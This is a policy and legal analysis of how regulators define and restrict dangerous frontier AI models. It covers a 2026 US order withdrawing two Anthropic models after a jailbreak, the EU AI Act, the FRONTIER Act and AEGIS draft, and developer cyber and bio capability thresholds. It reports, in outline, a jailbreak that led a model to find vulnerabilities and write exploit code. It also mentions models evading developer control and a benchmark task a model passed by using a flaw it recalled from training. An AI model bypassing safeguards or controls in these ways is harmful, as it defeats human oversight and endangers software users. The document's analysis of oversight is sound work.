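The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, relayed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

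At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, unless they were permanent residents, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down.

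Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it withdrew both models for everyone. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that the order would have disrupted far fewer people if Anthropic had collected nationality data, which it had chosen not to do for privacy reasons. Any law that makes a model's status depend on who uses it gives companies a reason to collect such data.

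On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners to use it, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but did not extend to Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, because the government trusted its users.

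The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic doesn't describe any change to the underlying model, so under Executive Order 14110's rule Fable 5 would have had the same status on 30 June as on 12 June.

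Anthropic also made promises that had little to do with the classifier. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Lutnick said in the letter lifting the controls that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organizations.

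### The legal basis and the missing standard

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries or be put to a military-intelligence use. Officials call this notice an "is informed" letter.

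Lutnick alleged that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. But the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account, which News Times reprinted. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not identify the military-intelligence uses that the models enabled.

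The published accounts of the letter also contain no capability standard, such as a test, score or level of hacking ability. Lutnick named two models and cited a legal test about who might obtain them, so another developer could not have used the letter to work out whether its own model was dangerous enough to restrict.

The order resembled an assessment-based rule because an official had reached a conclusion about particular models, but it lacked the stated standard such a rule needs. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026). The government may therefore have assessed the models carefully,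 but Kessler did not explain what standard they had failed to meet.

The order was also much broader than one would expect from its legal grounds. The regulation on military intelligence concerns a limited set of countries, but Lutnick's licence requirement applied both to a Canadian accountant and to a Russian intelligence officer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that earlier letters of this kind had typically restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

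In a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology, as they said the 2018 act required. Kessler later testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one for such a letter.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

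Anthropic's main objection was that other public models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It said its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities. It also said eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, had reproduced the one demonstration of an exploit. The company argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would essentially stop developers from releasing new frontier models.

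This argument is about marginal risk, and it would not hold under every law. California's SB 53, for example, makes no allowance for what competitors' models can already do.

Anthropic's comparison also showed only that weaker models could match what the jailbreak had produced, not everything Fable 5's underlying model could do. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If Amazon's technique could have been extended to more dangerous requests, the modest results in its report would have understated the danger.

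Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos. It said that Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. On this account, the jailbreak got answers to requests within that margin but not to the dangerous ones. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. CAISI's finding would be good evidence if CAISI had published it, but the report comes from the company whose product was at issue.

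Government officials gave several reasons for the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Another official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

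These reasons imply different conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with a better classifier and reduce the risk of diversion by vetting its users. But it could do little about the government's own defences. If those were the concern, a model that was too dangerous in June might be acceptable in July without having changed. When Lutnick announced the reversal, he wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear from that statement which concern had been decisive.

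Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a jailbreak by how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first criterion. Such a scale could make it easier to apply a law that judges products, though a jailbreak's score could rise within hours if someone posted it online.

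Rasser proposes that the government's response should also vary with severity. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a high-risk capability behind safeguards that people can bypass would justify temporary restrictions and controlled access. This approach is easier to defend than treating every jailbreak as grounds for a global shutdown, because almost every product has some weakness.

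### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law usually concerns goods or information that someone sends abroad or gives to a foreigner, and it wasn't clear that Anthropic's customers had received either. Rozenshtein identifies three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the model's weights, dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model. These correspond roughly to judging the bare model, the product and the user.

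The weights fit export law best because anyone who has them can run the model. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers and never gives them to customers, so an export control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might be needed to fix a jailbreak.

Outputs could count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something export law already covers, such as certain hacking tools. A user clearly receives the model's answer, so this theory avoids the problem with the weights. It also makes safeguards legally important, because little is left to control if the classifiers block such answers. But Lutnick identified no controlled item that the outputs would help someone develop, and he required a licence for the models themselves.

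The argument for controlling all access relies on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat access to Fable 5 as a release, since the user only sends a prompt and receives an answer. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

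Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

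Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to distil its abilities into another model, so access gradually becomes a transfer of technology. The essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison supports Anthropic's legal argument but is less persuasive about the danger, because distillation is cheap and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing it. Even so, concern about distillation would more easily justify restricting certain laboratories or very heavy use than banning every foreign user.

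MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority under the export control and emergency powers statutes. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left Legion with much less to ask a court for. The bureau's November rule on remote computing doesn't settle the question either. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls the chips used in data centres, so it can restrict remote computing without treating a model's answer as an export.

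### Naming models instead of defining them

Naming the two models let Commerce act within hours. An "is informed" letter takes effect without the public comment that ordinary rulemaking requires, and the department didn't have to write a definition that would work for other companies. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the best case for this approach, which is that if a jailbreak might give foreign users dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. Naming a model also sets no threshold that its developer could design around, as Nvidia did with its chips.

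An order that names specific models does not apply to other models that are equally dangerous. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the government restricted two products and left the same ability available elsewhere. If the government was right that Fable 5 gave access to something worse, a competitor's model with that ability would still have been unrestricted until its developer received a letter. Officials were not concerned only about Anthropic, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. But they dealt with the two companies separately, without a published rule that applied to both.

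The lack of a general standard also made it harder to dispel suspicions about motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. The government may have had evidence it could not publish, so this doesn't prove retaliation. If the government had stated a standard, outsiders could at least have asked whether officials were applying it consistently.

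Once the letter arrived, Anthropic knew exactly which models it covered, so the order was as easy for the company to apply as any definition could be. But Anthropic could not have known in advance that its release would lead to a licence requirement, and customers had to find out whether their own software used the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in National Law Review (2026), advised companies to check model names, aliases and any systems that automatically sent requests to another model.

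Commerce could have moved from restrictions by name to a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials had identified the technical parameters that concerned them, they could publish a control under a temporary export category, so every developer could see which thresholds mattered. The Atlantic Council's analysis goes further and recommends publishing the capabilities that trigger review, the severity that justifies emergency action, the notice period and the means of appeal.

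The administration's own framework gives developers less guidance. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, set up a voluntary process in which companies could share models with the government up to 30 days before release. Classified benchmarking determines which models the process covers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow this process. A developer can conclude that it should show the government a new model before release, but it still can't tell how capable a model must be for the government to restrict it.

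## Definitions that rest on an assessment of the model

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter of June 2026 restricted two models without stating a standard they had failed. The EU's AI Act provides both a power to classify particular models and a standard for doing so. Two American proposals, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's AEGIS draft, would let the government stop a particular model that posed an urgent danger.

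### How the EU classifies a model

Under the Act, companies with "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they pose, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes Article 51, which puts a model in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

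Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The definition does not specify a test score, task or weapon. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. The company may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument as too weak, the model stays in the category.

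The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it has to give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the category.

Annex XIII gives seven criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
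- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses in the EU;
- its number of registered end users.

The Act doesn't give these criteria weights, so the Commission can rely mainly on test results if a model is small but unusually able.

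### A weak model above the threshold and a strong one below it

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, mostly on text in small European languages. The model translates well and is mediocre at everything else. The Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, so the company has to persuade the Commission that it does not.

The obvious evidence is a comparison of the model's test scores with those of the leading models. But the company wants a low score, so the Commission should ask how hard the company tried to bring out the model's abilities.

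The timing makes this harder, because the company knows its training compute in advance and the two weeks may run out before it has a finished model to test. The company would then have to argue from forecasts. If the Commission rejected the argument and the finished model turned out as weak as the company had predicted, the company might have trouble reopening the question, because Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission itself has designated.

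Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, describes the rebuttal as showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. Under Article 52, the test is whether the model poses systemic risk. The two tests usually give the same result, since the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. But a company might argue that good safeguards remove the risk. This argument looks weaker because "specific characteristics" seems to refer to the model more than to the classifiers around it, though the wording doesn't exclude it.

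The presumption doesn't apply to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which by its developer's account matched the leading American models with about a third of the threshold compute. The duty to notify still applies if the model has high-impact capabilities, because Article 52 ties that duty to capabilities, not compute. But a company below the threshold has little reason to run the comparison that would bring its model into the category.

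The Commission would probably have to act itself. Although the compute criterion weighs against designating a model like this, the Commission could designate it on its benchmark results, since equivalent capabilities are enough. California officials have no such power over a model below their state's threshold. But the European power helps only if the Commission or the scientific panel notices the model.

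### Comparing models with the most advanced ones

A definition that required a set score would go out of date as models improved. Article 3(64) avoids this by comparing each model with the best models at the time. Maldonado favours a definition whose standard rises with the best models, partly because a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year.

The Act doesn't define how close a model must come to the most advanced ones. Read strictly, "match or exceed" covers only the leading models and their equals. If one laboratory moved far ahead, all its competitors' models might suddenly fall outside the category. The plural "models" suggests a leading group, but the Act doesn't specify its size. The presumption also covers models that are well behind the leaders. Maldonado notes that xAI's Grok 3 passed 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, in February 2025, so a new model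 that only just passes 10²⁵ may have a good case for rebutting the presumption.

A more serious problem is that a model can leave the category without becoming any safer. Let c be the level of a model's capability, F(t) the level of the most advanced models at time t, and D the level at which a model could help cause a disaster. The model has high-impact capabilities while c ≥ F(t), and it is dangerous while c ≥ D. Competitors keep raising F(t), while c stays where it was or rises a little as people build better harnesses. Once

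F(t) > c ≥ D

the model is outside the definition and still dangerous.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how quickly a model can fall behind. It came out in December 2024, and by the time the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, several companies had released stronger models. So a model that was among the best at its release could have fallen behind the best before the duties applied to anyone, even though its own capabilities hadn't changed.

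A purely relative definition can also wrongly include weak models. The most advanced language models of 2018 could do little more than continue a short passage of text, but they would have met such a definition because nothing better existed.

There are reasons to remove older models from the frontier category. Once stronger models are widely available, an older one may add little risk, defenders have had time to prepare for what it can do, and officials understand it better. The Institute for Law & AI paper discusses definitions based on such familiarity and gives the Toxic Substances Control Act as a precedent. That American law requires a licence to manufacture a "new" chemical, meaning any chemical not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. Similarly, an AI model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood its capabilities and risks well enough.

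Regulators can understand a danger without having reduced it. A criminal who wants help with a pathogen needs only a model that is good enough, and an older one may be the better choice if it lacks the strong safeguards of newer models. Software companies can lower the risk from old hacking models by patching the flaws those models find, but nobody can protect the public against a new virus as quickly.

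The Act's fixed threshold partly prevents models from leaving the category too early. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is still presumed to belong there as competitors improve, and a company whose model the Commission has designated must ask for a reassessment. The threshold is a poor proxy for capability, but under it the company must show that its model no longer belongs. A safer rule would keep a model in the category until an assessor found that it was no longer dangerous, regardless of how many better models existed.

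Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. She also wants the number of covered models to stay relatively small. These aims conflict if dangerous capabilities spread to many models. If 200 models could help someone make a weapon, a definition based on that capability would cover all 200. A small category makes sense if the purpose is to focus officials' limited attention on unfamiliar models, but it doesn't suit a law meant to cover every model that can do serious harm.

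### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that they had released on 4 June. Seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

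The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license "independent verification organizations". The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes an earlier version in which CAISI would have run this system. Each of the largest developers would have to retain a verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Its work would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

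The verifier would judge whether the company had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier estimates a 1 per cent chance each year of an incident costing $100 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A general assistant that brings $5 billion a year in benefits would pass, while a specialized model with the same risk and $200 million a year in benefits would fail.

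Weighing benefits is reasonable when deciding whether society should accept a model, but two equally dangerous models can then get opposite results. The estimates would also be very uncertain. The assistant would fail too if the chance of the incident were 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and nobody can yet measure such a probability well enough to distinguish 1 per cent from 10 per cent.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because it doesn't fix one testing method in the statute. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved poor. The bill lists obsolete methods as a ground for revocation, which answers much of the objection that a test written into law will become outdated. Fathom also describes the verifiers as accountable for real-world outcomes. The threat of losing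 a licence does make them accountable, but legal liability adds much less, because a person injured in a catastrophe could hold a verifier liable only by proving wilful misconduct.

### When the Commerce Secretary could act

A verifier that found inadequate mitigation and an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral.

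The bill defines "catastrophic risk" almost as California's SB 53 does, with the same casualty and damage figures. But its definition refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" rather than "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and it adds cyber weapons to the list. The bill could therefore cover a model that helps a human hacker build a powerful attack tool, which SB 53 largely doesn't cover.

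Read literally, the new phrase would exempt the most accessible models, because anyone can buy access to a commercial chatbot and its help is therefore in a sense publicly available. The sponsors can't have meant this. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) refers to assistance "not otherwise publicly available", and the word "otherwise" would be worth adding to the bill.

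"Imminent catastrophic risk" is harder to interpret. The bill defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to a disaster. Suppose a model now on sale could help a capable group make a pathogen, but the work would take three years. The risk is present because the group can use the model today, even though the disaster is years away. The Secretary could therefore act at once under the literal definition, but would have to wait under the ordinary meaning of "imminent".

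A court might prefer the narrower reading, because otherwise "imminent" would add very little to "catastrophic risk". Fathom seems to read the bill that way, since it asks Congress to let officials push companies to fix gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The choice of reading matters a lot for biological risks, where the model's contribution may come long before anyone is hurt.

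The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. He would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if there was no time. A final order would require a written finding with its factual basis and would lapse after 90 days unless he renewed it on a new finding. Each order would have to describe the source of the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

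The company could ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar order could have ended before any court reviewed it.

The bill might not have prevented the June order. Any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill. But Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence users would obtain the models. The government could argue that this was a different ground and that export law still applied. Anthropic would reply that the danger officials had in mind was a catastrophic cyberattack, and the outcome would depend on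 how far a court would look past the stated reason.

Under the bill, July's Hugging Face breach would also be more likely to require a report than to justify an order to stop it. Developers would have to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours, and unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill has no general exemption for incidents that begin in tests. The Secretary could issue an order only after finding a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models.

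### Trahan's revisions

On 19 November Trahan outlined changes that would lower the threshold for government action. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the changes would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. They would also expand independent verification and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. The full text was not yet available on 25 November.

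This is close to what Fathom had asked for. Under the revisions, a finding that a company's safeguards are inadequate could lead to a binding order, whereas under the July bill it leads mainly to reports and recommendations unless the danger is also imminent. Officials could act early enough to prevent a slow-moving biological threat, but they would be acting on evidence about a disaster that was still hypothetical. The law would therefore need to define much more clearly how inadequate the safeguards have to be.

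Trahan would also keep stronger state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Her office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets in its summary. Supporters of a single federal rule want to spare companies overlapping regulations. But if the federal definition missed a class of dangerous models, the July version would prevent states from writing a better one for those duties.

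The bill has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists H.R. 9925 as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports 11 co-sponsors from both parties as of 18 November, but notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

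### Anthropic's AEGIS draft

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report of 16 October that Anthropic has been offering members of Congress a narrower bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's casualty or damage thresholds. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

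The draft's term for this is "imminent enumerated risk". "Enumerated" means that the law lists the permitted grounds, so an assessor can't add one. If a model were about to help a group make a nerve agent, the Commerce Secretary could act under the FRONTIER Act, which lists chemical weapons. If the reported list is accurate, AEGIS would give the government no power to act in that case unless it also involved a cyberattack or a loss of control.

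Under AEGIS, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine both the laboratories and their frontier models. A laboratory could pay its evaluator if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent enumerated risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start at the verifier's determination, which may come much sooner. If an evaluator discovered the danger in the first week of a two-month review, it would have to report it within days under the FRONTIER Act but might be allowed to wait until the review ended under AEGIS.

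The department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia for an order to suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. No other part of the government could suspend any of these.

Anthropic has an interest in this requirement, since the government forced it to withdraw its best models in June without going to court. But the argument for a judge doesn't depend on who makes it. A judge would require evidence before the restriction began and would have no stake in disputes between officials and a company. The drawback is delay, and even a day could be too long if a model were already attacking hospitals. Courts can hear emergency applications within hours, but officials would first have to gather evidence and explain a technical danger to someone who may know little about AI.

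An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the AEGIS draft would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading laboratories had done, but also "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override certain state laws, including California's. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent only if AEGIS is strong enough to count as one.

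| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Secretary | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Standard | Capabilities or impact equal to the most advanced models | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | Foreseeable risk from one of three listed sources |
| Urgency required | None | Imminent | Imminent |
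| Result | Continuing duties for the company | Suspension or restriction | Suspension |

An assessment has different consequences under these laws. The Commission's finding places a model in a category whose duties may last for years, so the Commission can reasonably act before there is any sign of an attack. The American findings would stop a product, which helps to explain why they require a more urgent danger. But a high threshold for stopping a model doesn't justify an equally high one for making its developer improve its safeguards, and Trahan's revisions would set a separate threshold for each.

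### Who gets assessed

The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on compute and money, although Saxena writes that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do. Its compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. Only a "very large" developer has to retain a verifier. A developer is very large if, together with its affiliates, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A company that spent $9 billion could train an identical model and have only the lower tiers' duties, such as publishing a safety framework and paying for an annual audit of whether it follows that framework.

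Compute can still serve as a first filter, and LawAI's comments on the draft California report called capability evaluations a promising complement to it. The European Commission can apply the EU's rules to models below the compute threshold, but the FRONTIER Act gives no one that power. Under the Act, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order for a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, even if a verifier had tested it and reported that it was unusually good at designing pathogens.

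The bill makes a partial exception for distillation. An emergency order would also apply to models of any size later trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. But the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. An unrelated company that copied the model's abilities through ordinary customer access would probably be free to continue.

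The Under Secretary could raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when setting the compute threshold, even though such advances are usually a reason to lower it.

AEGIS also needs to distinguish the frontier models that evaluators must examine from other models. Its list of three sources then limits the possible consequences of the evaluators' findings.

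## How assessors reach a finding and who may change the standard

The fullest public record of how people classify particular models comes from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have each defined levels of dangerous capability, and each decides which of its own models reach them. Neither is an independent assessor, but a government applying a written standard to a new model would face most of the same difficulties.

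### What the levels say

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity:

- A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It might do so by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".
- A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a person gives it only a general goal.

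A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one that engineers have strengthened against attack. The difference between the levels depends partly on words of degree that the framework doesn't define, such as "reasonably" and "many".

In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High differently, as covering models able to produce zero-day exploits that work remotely on well-defended targets, or to "meaningfully assist" people with sophisticated, hard-to-detect break-ins. The first part sounds more like Critical, while the second seems easier to meet than the framework's High, because a model can assist with an operation without automating it. A court could not treat the post and the framework as setting the same test.

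Anthropic calls its levels for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that a CB-1 model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A CB-2 model would be capable of "functionally replacing rare expert talent", which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's policy, gives a fuller version of CB-1 that covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Obtaining and deploying a weapon takes different skills from synthesizing one, so the system card's shorter wording could affect the finding in a close case.

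The CB-2 level changed in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording focused on assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new wording requires a model that could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification in one document but wrote in its policy log that the update "revises our threshold" to track the threat better (Anthropic, 2026).

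Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2. It said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such a model might well have met the old wording. The new wording may describe the danger more accurately, since help for a competent team matters less if the team still lacks the one skill it needs. But a company that revises a threshold shortly before a close decision can't easily show that the decision didn't influence the revision.

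### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

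Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still said only that Astra "may" be Critical, but the company required its strictest security for all work involving the model, and many training and evaluation jobs remained paused. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the company's first model to reach that level. The release began two days later.

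The automated tests were weaker evidence than they first appeared. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into exploits. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws.

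The stronger evidence came from experts who watched Astra attack real software. They gave it a goal, source code and common research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself in parallel, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser's protections. The experts then found that the browser build they had tested lacked some of the official release's security features, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

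These abilities are very serious, but they don't by themselves prove that a model meets every part of the definition. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and a developer fighting the designation in court would say so. OpenAI could reasonably answer that such well-defended software is a good sample, and that nobody can test every critical system. Its framework allows this inference, because a finding reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" as well as test scores. A definition that required proof for each system would be easier to contest and much slower to apply.

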